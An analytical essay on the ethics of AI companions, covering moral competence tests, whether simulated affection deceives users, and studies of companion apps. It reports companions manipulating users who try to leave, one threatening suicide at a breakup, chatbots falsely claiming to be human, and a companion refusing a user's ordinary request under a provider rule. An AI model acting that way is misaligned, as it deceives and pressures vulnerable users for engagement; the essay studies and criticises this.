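The most ambitious claim was that machines might be morally better than people because they would be consistent and free of bias. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that we could know this only if we had a standard of moral truth to judge them by. They add that moral judgement may require emotions, and that people who hand their moral decisions to machines may lose the skill of making them. Moor thought machines, like people, could be competent without being perfect, and compared them to a chess program that plays well without being conscious. But unlike moral questions, a chess game has a result that everyone agrees on. Some researchers also said that building moral machines would teach us about morality. Moor agreed, because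 programming an idea forces the programmer to make it clear, while Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubted that ethical theories have much to do with how people actually reason. Whoever is right, the prospect of learning about morality is a reason to do research, not to sell companions.

They concluded that governments should place a moratorium on selling robots that claim to have ethical reasoning skills. Other philosophers objected, and some argued for selling such robots. The proposal is now dated, because language models acquired their moral reasoning along with everything else they learned from text, and nobody could easily remove it and keep the fluent conversation. But the proposal's focus on claims is still useful, because a provider that advertises its companion as ethical or caring should have to show what it means by this.

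### Sparrow's objection and Danaher's behaviourism

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, thinks the whole project rests on a mistake about ethics. He imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma. The father would probably live another decade in reduced health with further treatment, but his organs could save three people if he dies. Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it recommends and sleeps well. Sparrow also imagines Brian, who uses an app to work out his mortgage payments. Brian has behaved sensibly, but Sparrow expects most readers to find Adam shallow.

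He explains the difference by saying that ethical problems belong to particular people. Anyone could do Brian's sums for him, but Adam can't hand over his decision, and if he regrets it, the remorse will be his. Drawing on the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow adds that the force of moral advice depends partly on the life of the person who gives it. The same sentiment can be profound when it comes from someone who has lived by it and banal when it's printed on a tea towel. Machines have no such life, so they can't stand behind their words. We also couldn't make sense of a machine feeling remorse, at least for the foreseeable future, so a decision is never the machine's own in the way that Adam's is his.

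This argument is convincing about moral authority, since a companion that tells a bereaved user "I know how hard this is" has nothing in its past to support the sentence. It establishes less about conduct. Sparrow accepts that a machine's choices can have better or worse consequences and convey more or less respect for people, and that its advice may sometimes be useful in the way a book's is. If a companion suggests waiting until morning to send an angry message, that is good advice whatever its source. Like Ryan, Sparrow holds human beings responsible for what AI does.

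In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, John Danaher defends a nearly opposite attitude to machines, which he calls ethical behaviourism. He argues that if a robot consistently behaves like a being with moral status, meaning one that can be wronged, people should treat the robot as having that status too. He accepts that consciousness may be what ultimately matters, but argues that we never observe another being's consciousness and have to infer it from behaviour. If a friend limps into the office and then goes running the next day, we conclude that he was faking only because we have seen more of his behaviour.

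Danaher's theory is about how people should treat robots, so it doesn't directly answer Sparrow, who asks whether robots can be ethical. But one can extend it to his question. We judge whether people are kind by what they do over the years, so it may seem unfair to demand more of a machine.

The same behaviour can have different explanations. Danaher discusses Michael Hauskeller's objection that a robot's programming already explains what it does, so its behaviour gives us no reason to believe in anything behind it. Danaher replies that evolution designed humans too, in a sense, and this doesn't count against them. *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* (2020), a critique, holds that the strongest version of his theory relies on inference to the best explanation. If so, Hauskeller's objection is serious for companions. The best explanation for a friend's ten years of kindness is usually that she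 cares, but a companion's training on human writing and its persona prompt explain its kind messages well enough without any caring.

Danaher could reply that he counts everything observable as behaviour, including brain activity, so researchers might one day use evidence from inside a model to tell the explanations apart. He could also reply that he requires consistency, which people can test now.

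### A user who wants to cut off her sister

We can ask what a moral companion would do without settling whether it has an inner life. It should be honest, including about itself. It should respect the user's other relationships, even though they compete with it for her time, and be willing to disagree with her. The hardest requirement is that it care about her good for her own sake.

Suppose Nora, who lives alone, writes to her AI companion late one evening. Her sister has forgotten her birthday again, and Nora wants help writing a message to end contact.

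The provider may have a rule against encouraging users to break with their families. A companion that follows it will decline to write the message and recommend a counsellor. This protects the provider but leaves Nora alone with her anger. Declining would be much worse if her sister had been stealing from her. The provider can add an exception for abuse, but then the companion has to judge whether Nora is describing abuse, which is the kind of judgement the rule was supposed to make unnecessary. A rule of respecting adults' decisions is no better, since the companion would simply write the message.

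A companion trained to please would tell Nora that she deserves better, that cutting her sister off is brave, and that it will always be there for her. She would probably feel better that night. But the companion would have praised a serious decision after reading one angry paragraph. If she goes through with it, she will have one less person to talk to and more free evenings to spend on the app, even if nobody at the company intended this.

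A good friend would ask what happened. She might remember that the sister drove Nora to hospital in the spring. She would say that ending the relationship over a birthday seems too harsh, and offer to help write a message telling the sister how hurt Nora is. If the friend then learned that the sister had been emptying Nora's bank account, she would change her mind. And if Nora still wanted to send the original message in the morning, the friend would accept that the decision was Nora's.

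A companion could write nearly all of this if its software had saved the note about the hospital. It couldn't truthfully say that it once stopped speaking to its own brother and regretted it, which might be the most persuasive thing the friend can say. Sparrow's point about authority applies here. The friend would also be glad to see the sisters reconciled even if it meant seeing less of Nora, which is a large part of caring about someone for their own sake.

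### What tests of moral competence have found

A good reply to Nora depends on noticing what matters in a rambling message and asking about what is missing. Few tests examine either ability. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers published from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models. Only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information, and by their assessment only one made the model find the morally relevant details for itself. The others supplied scenarios with those details already highlighted. Three quarters of the papers graded models against a reference answer, although reasonable people often disagree about such cases.

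Some recent tests look at reasoning instead of verdicts. *MoReBench* (2025) has 1,000 moral scenarios, each with a list of criteria that experts think a good analysis should meet or mistakes it should avoid. Strong models satisfied only about 60–75% of these criteria. Zhu and Lazar suspected that these scores were too low. They gave models the experts' task of writing the criteria, and the lists from three leading models covered 84–89% of the content of the experts' lists. They also found that 44% of the experts' criteria were too specific by the benchmark's own standard. After they had these rewritten, the average score rose from 71% to 89%.

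This is good evidence that language models know what the considerations are, but weaker evidence that they reason well. Broader criteria are easier to satisfy, so scores were bound to rise somewhat. A very small model, LLaMA 3.2 3B, also covered 81% of the experts' points, which suggests that listing considerations isn't very difficult. Zhu and Lazar say that a model could do well here and still fail in messier settings, and that their results don't settle whether models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons.

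Knowing the moral considerations also doesn't guarantee acting on them. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that 13 models overwhelmingly used language typical of the highest stages of human moral development, whatever the model's size or the dilemma. In some models, the stated reasons didn't match the chosen action. The study calls this "moral ventriloquism" and suggests that training teaches models how mature moral reasoning sounds, but presents this explanation as unproven.

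The most worrying results concern consistency. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) tested whether a model gives the same answer when only the wording changes, and whether its answers shift steadily in one direction as the stakes rise, without judging which answers are correct. They put nine models through three simulated jobs, with five wordings and five levels of severity for each, and ran every combination 100 times. In one job, the model had to decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who had already declined it because of the cost.

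For eight of the nine models, rewording alone changed how often they took the action by more than 50 percentage points in at least one case. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the largest change was 99 points, so it almost always took the action under one wording and almost never under another. Doing well in one job didn't predict doing well in the others. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 when handling a chemical spill and 0.21 when answering a bank customer's questions about data. The models handled changes in the stakes better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade 96% of the time when it cost very little and 2% of the time when it cost half the customer's pension.

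Settings that users never see can matter as much as wording. In a separate simulation of insider trading, Libert and colleagues varied the "temperature", which controls how random a model's choice of words is. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5% of runs at the lowest setting and 53% at a middle setting. Three other models did not break them at any setting.

These results come from a small sample of three scripted jobs, each with a yes-or-no choice. None of the jobs involved companionship, and stronger models have come out since. But users write to a companion in their own words, so whether Nora gets the good friend's reply may depend on how she phrases her message. The results also count against calling such models moral on Danaher's approach, which relies on consistent behaviour that these models didn't show.

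Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (2026), in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, warn of a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates moral reasoning without the underlying competence. They recommend adversarial tests to expose imitation and other tests to find positive evidence of competence. A model that passed both would be less likely to have succeeded through lucky imitation, and people would have better grounds to expect it to behave well in new situations. But passing wouldn't show that the model cares about anyone, because a sufficiently good imitation would pass too.

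### What a rule-maker can require

A legislature can prohibit conduct, such as disparaging a user's relatives to keep her talking. It can't order a companion to care about Nora, and it doesn't need to decide whether a machine could. An inspector can check for the prohibited conduct by sending the same request in a hundred different wordings. The results on consistency suggest that a rule should set a maximum failure rate across many wordings and long conversations, because a provider can easily find one conversation in which its companion behaves well.

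Even care for the user's own sake can be partly tested. If a companion serves the user only when this also serves the provider, its replies will serve her less well when their interests conflict, such as when she wants to cancel her subscription or spend the weekend with her sister. An inspector can compare those replies with the ones she gets when the provider has nothing to lose. The comparison would show whether she can count on the companion when her interests cost the provider money, though it wouldn't reveal a motive.

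Moor's highest grade matters for laws that would protect companions themselves. If companions ever became conscious, people might owe them something, and deleting one could wrong the companion as well as its user. Lawmakers can adopt rules that protect users before that question is settled.

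## Does a companion deceive its user by acting as if it cares?

By 2002 Sony had sold about 90,000 AIBOs, plastic robot dogs that wagged their tails and changed eye colour to show one of six "emotions". Sony promoted AIBO as "a true companion with real emotions and instincts", and some researchers hoped that robot pets would keep lonely old people company. *The March of the Robot Dogs* (Sparrow, 2002) called this plan misguided and unethical.

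Sparrow's argument starts from what makes a real dog good company. A dog has experiences of its own, so its owner can share a walk with it, and its pleasure when she comes home is real. The robot dog AIBO had no experiences, so an owner could get the deeper benefits of having a pet only by mistaking it for something that felt affection. Sparrow expected owners to know they had bought a robot, but he thought anyone who loved it as they would a real dog must be making this mistake subconsciously.

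He considered such owners more foolish than wicked, since people have only a weak duty to see the world accurately. He judged the makers more harshly, arguing that they do wrong if they intended or could have foreseen that people would become attached through false beliefs. He compared robot pets to a virtual reality machine that convinces bedridden grandparents that they are going to balls and skiing downhill. He wrote that few of us would think this an acceptable answer to their loneliness, even if they came to prefer it. He did not object to giving an old person a robot as entertainment, like a television.

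The comparison is powerful, but perhaps partly because readers suspect that the family has stopped visiting. The arrangement would seem much less sinister if the family still visited and the grandmother put on the headset herself one evening a week. Sparrow's claim about subconscious belief is also hard to test, because the only evidence for the belief is the affection it is supposed to explain.

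### Can there be deception if nobody meant to deceive?

Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, argue that deception can occur without any intent to deceive. Birds avoid the viceroy butterfly because it looks like the inedible monarch, though the viceroy did not plan the resemblance. Some people with dementia believe that a baby doll is a real baby, try to feed it and give up their own bed for it, though its manufacturer only meant to make a toy. On this view, a user who believes that a robot cares about her has been deceived, whatever its designers intended.

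The Sharkeys think that whether the deception is wrong depends on its likely effects. They accept that PARO, the robotic seal, can improve the well-being of vulnerable people, but they worry that users may neglect other people for a robot, that relatives will visit less because the robot seems to meet the need, and that people will overestimate what a machine understands. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a version of this last problem, in which simulated empathy, or a label such as "compassionate", leads users to expect therapeutic help that the chatbot can't give.

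The Sharkeys are replying to Sorell and Draper, who hold that deception requires intentionally creating a false belief, and that it is wrong only when it manipulates people in the deceiver's interest. Language models make the Sharkeys' view more attractive. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, point out that a chatbot's human-likeness comes mainly from its language and often arises without deliberate design. A model trained on human writing may well produce "I missed you" even if nobody asked for it. But once the provider knows that the companion writes this and that users believe it, leaving it in is a choice. The dispute about intention therefore matters less the longer a product has been on sale.

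Judging by effects has its own drawback, because it permits a false "I missed you" that does the user good and that she never sees through. Anyone who objects to the grandparents' skiing trips will probably object to this lie too.

### Danaher's three kinds of deception

In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher agrees that a robot can deceive without having a mind. He defines a robot as deceiving when it gives a signal that breaks the expectations people normally attach to that signal, and this serves a further purpose, either the robot's or someone else's. He divides deceptions by what they are about.

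- **External state deception** concerns the world outside the robot. A medical robot might mislead a patient about her health to sell her unnecessary treatment.
- **Superficial state deception** suggests that the robot has a feeling or ability that it lacks.
- **Hidden state deception** conceals an ability that the robot does have. In Danaher's example, a robot turns its eyes away from someone while a concealed camera keeps recording.

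Danaher thinks a medical robot that lies raises no new ethical problem, because the rules for human liars cover it. He also argues that a robot that acts as if it has feelings usually isn't deceiving anyone. This follows from his ethical behaviourism, the view that consistent affection from a robot gives us as good a reason to believe in its feelings as it would from a person. A robot that is affectionate on some days and works against its user's interests on others may be a false friend, but the evidence for this is its inconsistent behaviour.

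Danaher considers concealment much worse, because it can amount to betrayal. He takes his account of betrayal from the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who distinguishes "thin" relations, such as buying something from a stranger, from "thick" ones, such as friendship and family, which rest on a shared history and a sense of belonging. Betrayal gives someone good reason to rethink what a thick relation meant, and it typically involves a third party, as an affair does. Danaher argues that companion robots can enter thick relations because companies sell them as friends and because they share people's lives. A companion that secretly serves an outsider is then closer to having an affair than to breaking a contract. The manufacturer can't reply that the robot was loyal to its maker all along, because the shared history is with the user.

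Danaher thinks we can explain what is so bad about a robot's betrayal only if we accept that its affection was not fake, which he admits is ironic. That requirement seems wrong. A con man who pretends to be a widow's friend and sells her secrets has betrayed her because he invited her trust, even though the friendship was fake. So one can share Danaher's view of concealment and still agree with Sparrow about simulated feeling.

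### "I missed you"

Suppose Nora, the user who was angry with her sister, doesn't open the app for a week, and her companion writes "I missed you". Sparrow would say that the message can please her only if some part of her believes it. The Sharkeys would ask how it affects her. In Danaher's view, the message isn't deceptive as long as the companion's other behaviour is consistent with it.

Danaher's account doesn't fit a companion's "I missed you" very well. The sentence is partly a claim about the past week. A person who misses someone thinks about her or is distracted at work, but the language model was not running for Nora during that week. Danaher could answer that the server logs showing this aren't the kind of evidence he had in mind, but then a convincing enough performance would count as missing someone, whatever had happened during the week.

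The reason for the message also matters. If Nora writes "I'm back!" and the companion replies that it missed her, the reply is a conventional pleasantry. If the provider has set a timer to send the same words after three days of silence because they bring customers back, the message also conceals a purpose, which puts it close to what Danaher calls hidden state deception. Danaher says we should always ask whose motives a robot's signals really serve, and the timed message serves the provider's.

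*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that people can become attached to celebrities too, but that companions, unlike celebrities, can express needs to the user and appeal for her care. Nora may reply to such messages because she feels sorry for the companion.

### A companion that keeps records

A companion deceives its users when it gives the impression that nobody else will ever see what they write. Storing the conversations is not deceptive in itself, because users want a companion to remember things like their sister's name, and it can't do so without a record.

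In *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, Brinsa describes a blatant case of deception. A researcher posing as a 12-year-old chatted with Kai, a Character.AI character who said he was 21 and promised that "no one can see us". After the company went bankrupt, a bidder offered $10 million for a package that included users' chat histories. Character.AI has since said that the eventual buyer will not receive data from users under 18, but Kai's assurance was already false when he gave it, because the company held the conversation.

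Most cases are less crude. A provider may disclose its data practices in a privacy policy while the companion behaves like a discreet friend. On Danaher's definition, deception depends on the expectation that a signal raises, and a friend's sympathetic "you can tell me anything" raises a strong one. A clause that few users have read does little to change that expectation. The Sharkeys raise the same concern about children who confide in an internet-connected toy without knowing who might use what they tell it. Philosophers who disagree about nearly everything else in this debate can agree that this sort of concealment is deceptive, so it can be prohibited before they settle what simulated affection is.

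### Users who know it is a machine

Many users would find the charge of deception patronizing, because they know they are talking to an AI. *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026) describes Vera, a 44-year-old woman from Massachusetts who first used AI for tasks such as working out the calories in her dogs' food. She is now in a romance with a customized version of the chatbot Claude, which she calls Teddy. "I didn't go in to set up an AI companion," she said. "It just kind of happened."

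One reply to Sparrow is that people like Vera are taking part in a fiction. Audiences cry at films without believing, even subconsciously, that anyone has died. In *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, Rodogno uses the philosophical literature on such emotions to argue that affection for a robot pet need not be sentimental. In *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, Coeckelbergh (2017) compares these technologies to stage magic, in which the spectators help create the illusion and may know it is a trick. The robotics scholars Damiano and Dumouchel, whom Danaher discusses, go further and say that human-like cues set off emotional reactions directly, without any false belief.

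This reply answers Sparrow's claim that attachment requires a mistake. But knowing that something is fiction usually limits how it affects us. A reader may grieve for Anna Karenina but doesn't feel guilty about putting the book down. That limit seems not to hold for companions. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) studied teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots and found that knowing the AI was artificial did not prevent guilt, obligation, grief or distress. Knowing this even upsets some users. "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI," said a participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), who felt there was nobody else.

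*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies. The review concluded that people form meaningful connections with robots and chatbots, but that the studies do not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

The comparison with theatre also overstates the user's control, because the provider writes much of the script, and the script affects how she feels. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes an experiment that varied how far an AI sought a relationship with its users. The relationship-seeking AI increased users' sadness at the end of each week's conversations by about 6 percentage points, and their sense of being understood by about 10. According to the study, growing attachment isn't necessarily harmful,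 since it also happens in healthy human relationships. But agreeing to make-believe doesn't mean the user has agreed to a design that makes it sadder to stop.

The comparison with theatre fails for users who never agreed to a fiction. *Chatbots blurring lines between humans and software, researchers warn* (Kitson, 2026) reports on interviews with parents whose children are convinced that there is a person inside the computer or phone. Interviews with worried parents can't show how common this belief is. The psychologist Sherry Turkle of MIT thinks that AI is interfering with how children learn to tell people from objects.

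### What happens when people are told

Several legislatures now require reminders that a chatbot is not human, which is the obvious remedy if the problem is a false belief. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes an opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who doubt that the reminders work. They say that users who seek out a companion already know it isn't human, and multiple studies have found that knowing this does not stop people from forming strong attachments. Damiano and Dumouchel's theory would predict this, because if the emotional reaction never depended on a false belief, correcting the belief won't remove it.

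Telling users that a companion is artificial can also make them more open. Campos-Castillo says that people confide in a chatbot because they know it isn't human and think it won't judge them, tease them or turn the whole school against them, and that confiding then makes them feel closer to it. Frei and Sparzynski (2025), in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won’t Protect Users From AI Companions*, cite research in which knowing that a system was artificial led people to trust it more and tell it more about themselves, particularly if they were socially anxious. They also cite studies in which transparency made chatbots seem more relatable and less unsettling. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* mentions a finding that human-like features in counselling chatbots sometimes make people disclose less.

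Being more open with an AI could help a shy person who has told nobody about a problem. But people open up partly because they believe a machine won't pass on their secrets, and the company behind it can store, study or sell them. Telling users only that they are talking to an AI may therefore encourage them to share secrets that the company can exploit. Users are more likely to be wrong about who keeps the conversation than to mistake the AI for a person, and a notice about who keeps it would correct that mistake.

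Reminders that a chatbot isn't human may also cause distress. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo describe a "bittersweet paradox", in which people take comfort from a chatbot and are saddened that it isn't human. They fear that reminding an isolated person of this could make her feel more alone and, in extreme cases, contribute to suicidal thoughts. One young person who died by suicide had written in a final message of wanting to join the chatbot in its reality, but this case doesn't show that a reminder played any part. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo ran no experiment, and they call for research on how to word reminders and when to pause them.

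Researchers disagree about when reminders should appear. Frei and Sparzynski suggest that lawmakers consider limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations, where the illusion is strongest. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect reminders to do the most harm when the user is lonely and upset, which will often be during those same conversations. An experiment could settle this by randomly assigning long-term users to different reminder schedules and measuring both their distress and their dependence, but until someone runs one, legislatures can only guess at the right interval.

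### Asking a companion whether it is human

Another approach is to let users decide when to be told they are talking to an AI. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a chatbot may play a role but must answer truthfully when someone directly asks whether it is human or an AI. If the user asks "Are you my girlfriend?", it may say yes, because the paper treats this as a question about its role. The proposal suits people who enjoy the fiction, since they can leave it whenever they like. It doesn't help with "Do you really love me?", which matters more to some users, and it doesn't protect people who have stopped wondering whether they are talking to an AI.

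Current models don't reliably meet even this standard. Gausen and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, found that models often disclosed that they were AIs when acting as plain assistants, but did so much less often when instructed to play a persona, such as a woman called Jane. When instructed never to admit to being an AI, they almost never disclosed it.

The institute's larger test, *RealityTest* (2026), used 3,152 questions from 784 participants in 49 countries instead of questions from researchers. Participants read or heard part of a conversation, then wrote or said what they would ask to find out whether they were dealing with a human. Only 31% of the responses were direct questions about this. In others, participants asked whether the speaker was married or proposed a video call.

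The researchers then put the direct questions to models playing roles such as a bank's customer service agent or an AI companion, without telling them to hide anything. The 17 text models disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time, and the six speech models between 10% and 57%. GPT-4o, whose removal upset many users in 2025, did so 13% of the time, while the later GPT-5.1 did so 86% of the time. The phrasing of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model. A single instruction to conceal the truth brought even the best models below 30%. These figures are averages over many roles, so they don't show how often companions in particular disclose that they are AI.

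In November 2026 the legal scholar Andelka Phillips asked seven chatbots on five companion services whether they were human, and five claimed to be (Phillips, *The Ticker Tape*). On Character.AI, a time traveller answered "Yes, I am", and an Oscar Wilde character also claimed to be human, adding that he felt "an insatiable desire for better champagne". A time traveller on Kindroid said it was human, "mostly". A chatbot on Nomi replied "I definitely think I'm human", and when asked a further question said it knew it was "a Nomi" but couldn't say whether it was truly an AI. On Nastia, one chatbot admitted that it was "not quite human", while another claimed to be "fully flesh and blood". Only Pi said plainly that it was an AI and not a human.

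These were single exchanges, so they don't show how often each product gives a false answer, and different wording might have produced a different reply. Somebody who opens a chat with Oscar Wilde knows that he died in 1900, so his answer breaks Gausen and colleagues' rule without fooling anyone. The "flesh and blood" reply is more troubling because a worried user could easily believe it. Pi's answer shows that a product can tell the truth and still be friendly, since it went straight on to assure Phillips that it was "here with you, fully present".

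### What if the companion does feel something?

Sparrow and the Sharkeys assume that the machines of their time feel nothing, though Sparrow says his argument would no longer hold if someone built a robot with a real personality. Danaher leaves the question open. The question has become harder to dismiss because current models discuss their own possible experience so well. In *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, the science writer James Gleick describes how the biologist Richard Dawkins asked Claude what it was like to be Claude. Claude replied that it didn't know whether it had an inner life in any meaningful sense. After it had also discussed his novel with him, Dawkins concluded that it was conscious, but Gleick thinks Dawkins was seduced.

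Nobody has a test that would settle whether a companion is conscious. The model's own statements are poor evidence either way, because it learned from an enormous amount of human writing about inner life, and developers can train it to claim or deny feelings. Rules that would make companions deny having feelings, such as a North Carolina bill that Frei and Sparzynski praise, would therefore make them express more certainty than anyone has, though the denial may well be true. A companion that claims to love its user also expresses too much certainty, but in that case its provider profits if she believes it.

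Uncertainty about whether AI systems have feelings does little to justify a companion saying "I missed you". Even if a model had experiences while it was running, it wasn't running for Nora during the week she was away. Her companion could truthfully say that it is an AI, that nobody knows for certain whether systems like it feel anything, and that it was not waiting for her.

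## Do today's companions act in their users' interest?

It is easiest to see whose interest a companion serves when its user wants to stop talking, because the provider may gain if she stays. Many users say goodbye before they close the app, which gives the software a chance to respond. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched the records of three chatbots for expressions such as "goodbye" and "ttyl". People said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations, and in more than half of the longest ones.

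### How six apps answered a goodbye

The researchers tested PolyBuzz, Talkie, Character.AI, Chai, Replika and a wellness app called Flourish. In this stage, GPT-4o played the user, making small talk for four messages and then sending a line such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, 1,200 in all. Two researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative and agreed almost every time.

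Flourish never gave a manipulative reply. Across the other five apps, 37% of replies were manipulative. The share ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz, with Character.AI at 26.5% and Replika at 31%.

The 37% of replies counted as manipulative include some fairly mild remarks. About a third of the manipulative replies made the user feel she was leaving too soon, with lines like "You're leaving already?", which friends often say to each other. But in 21% of these replies the companion suggested that leaving would hurt it, and in 13% it pretended to hold the user back. Together, those two kinds made up about one in eight of all replies from the five apps, and they came after four messages of small talk with a stranger.

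The researchers say they don't know whether the behaviour comes from instructions, from training or from something nobody planned, so the companies' staff may not have written these lines. On Character.AI, users create the characters, and a character whose author made him jealous will probably plead more. Flourish shows that a provider can avoid the behaviour. It is a public benefit corporation, and it also had less to gain because it was the only one of the six that sold no premium extras at the time.

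### What those answers do to people

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and his co-authors had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to a chatbot named Jessie. Each participant then said goodbye and received one of six replies, chosen at random. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from an imaginary companion app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table shows both sets of results, along with each tactic's share of the manipulative replies from the real apps. The researchers did not test a sixth tactic, carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye, which made up the remaining 3% of those replies.

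| Tactic | Part of the reply | Share of manipulative replies | Average time stayed | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Goodbye and take care" (worded differently in the second experiment) | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Hurt feelings | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Pressure to answer | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
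| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |

Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral goodbye, and because the replies were assigned at random, they caused the difference. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the promise of "one more thing" made participants more curious but no more likely to expect to enjoy continuing, so enjoyment doesn't explain why they stayed. The promise worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so its effect doesn't depend on a long attachment.

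The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three quarters of them, the participant said again that they were leaving. Many stayed polite even when the chatbot wrote that it had grabbed them by the arm, and one offered to return "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Others wrote back angrily to complain, which also counted as engagement.

The effects are small in absolute terms, since even the most effective hook kept people in the conversation for less than an extra minute and a half. The participants were also paid and had just met Jessie. Nobody has run the same experiment on people who hear such lines from the same companion every night. Those people might learn to ignore the lines or find them harder to resist.

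The most worrying result is that the "one more thing" reply kept people longest without making them any more inclined to quit the app (last column). Market pressure gives a provider no reason to remove a tactic like that. Pleading and restraint did make people want to quit, so a sensible company might drop them without any law.

### Companions that resist being left

Ending a relationship is more serious than ending a chat. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (September 2026), Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had dated an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. The interviews lasted about an hour each, and 13 participants also shared excerpts from their chats. Some used dedicated apps such as Replika and Kindroid, while others dated ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek or Grok.

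One woman's Character.AI boyfriend criticized her dress before a party, and when she tried to break up with him, he threatened to kill himself. She knew he wasn't real, but the threat scared her out of trying another AI relationship. When another woman visited her human boyfriend in his city, her companion sent her notifications asking why she was with someone else. When a student complained that he was tired of studying, his companion said it was afraid he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he asked it what was wrong.

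Quarrels could also cost users money. One participant's companion would block her after an argument, and winning him back used up her daily free messages, so she had to pay for more. The app therefore earned more when its character behaved badly, though outsiders can't easily tell whether the company planned this.

Chen and Hiniker call such features "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning designs that benefit the product by exploiting people's impulse to build and look after relationships. Their examples show that companions do these things, and the chat excerpts make the accounts more credible than memory alone would. The examples don't show how often it happens. The researchers recruited on Reddit, RedNote and Discord, and participants chose which excerpts to share, so dramatic stories are probably over-represented. The boyfriend who threatened suicide was a user-made character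 based on a mentally ill man in a novel that his girlfriend hadn't read.

The companions were not always possessive. When one participant told her Replika that she wanted to go out and meet people, it encouraged her to go, but added that until then she would always have it. She later found it hard to delete the app. Such a reply can be hard to classify because it can both reassure a nervous student and give her a reason to stay in.

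### Why heavy users may be lonelier anyway

Researchers have to measure companions' effects separately from their conduct, because bad conduct doesn't prove bad effects. A companion that pleads at every goodbye might still leave its user happier than an evening alone would have, and a perfectly polite one might keep her from her friends. The most readily available evidence about these effects is misleading.

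The same circumstances can make someone lonely and lead them to use a companion heavily. Suppose a man's closest friend moves abroad, and he starts talking to a companion for two hours a night to fill his empty evenings. A survey the next month would find him lonely and using a companion heavily, but his friend's departure explains both. The companion may even have made him less lonely than he would otherwise have been, and the survey result would still look like evidence against it. Illness, night shifts or shyness can have the same effect for years.

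The Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates* surveyed 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 about romantic AI companions. Among people in human relationships, using one was associated with less stability and poorer communication, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Simulated Soulmates*. The AI may have damaged the relationships, or people in unhappy relationships may have turned to AI companions. The survey's lead author, Brian Willoughby, acknowledged both possibilities in a statement quoted by AfroTech.

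Surveying the same people twice helps a little, because researchers can account for how lonely each person was at the start. But if the man's friend moves away between the two surveys, the result will mislead in the same way. Randomly assigning who gets a companion solves this problem, because friends will move abroad about equally often in both groups, and any clear difference at the end comes from the companion. But random assignment only shows the effects of what was assigned, and several trials have become known for findings about something else.

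### Comfort over an evening, a week or six weeks

The best evidence in companions' favour covers short periods. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by De Freitas and three co-authors, reported experiments on whether companions relieve loneliness. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, talking to one relieved it more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-based AI assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. This seemed to be mainly because people felt heard. In one part of the research, participants talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week.

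These studies are experiments, so they can show that the companions caused the relief. Their lead author later documented the manipulative goodbyes too, so he does not seem to have picked a side. Still, the relief was temporary, and the companions were compared with strangers, which is a modest standard for a product that people call their best friend.

In another study described in the same review, daily texting with a companion reduced loneliness less than daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer. The comparison was slightly unfair because the human pairs had first met briefly in person. In a six-week study, college students who received a wellness companion reported better emotional and general well-being than students who didn't. That is encouraging, but results from a wellness app may not apply to apps built for romance.

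In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Princeton researchers Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to chat with a companion or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships with family and friends. A study of this size could easily miss a small effect in either direction, but the result counts against the idea that three weeks of moderate use does most people serious harm. People who saw the chatbot as more human-like reported that it affected their relationships more. This is only an association, because the researchers did not assign people to see it that way.

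### Four weeks with ChatGPT

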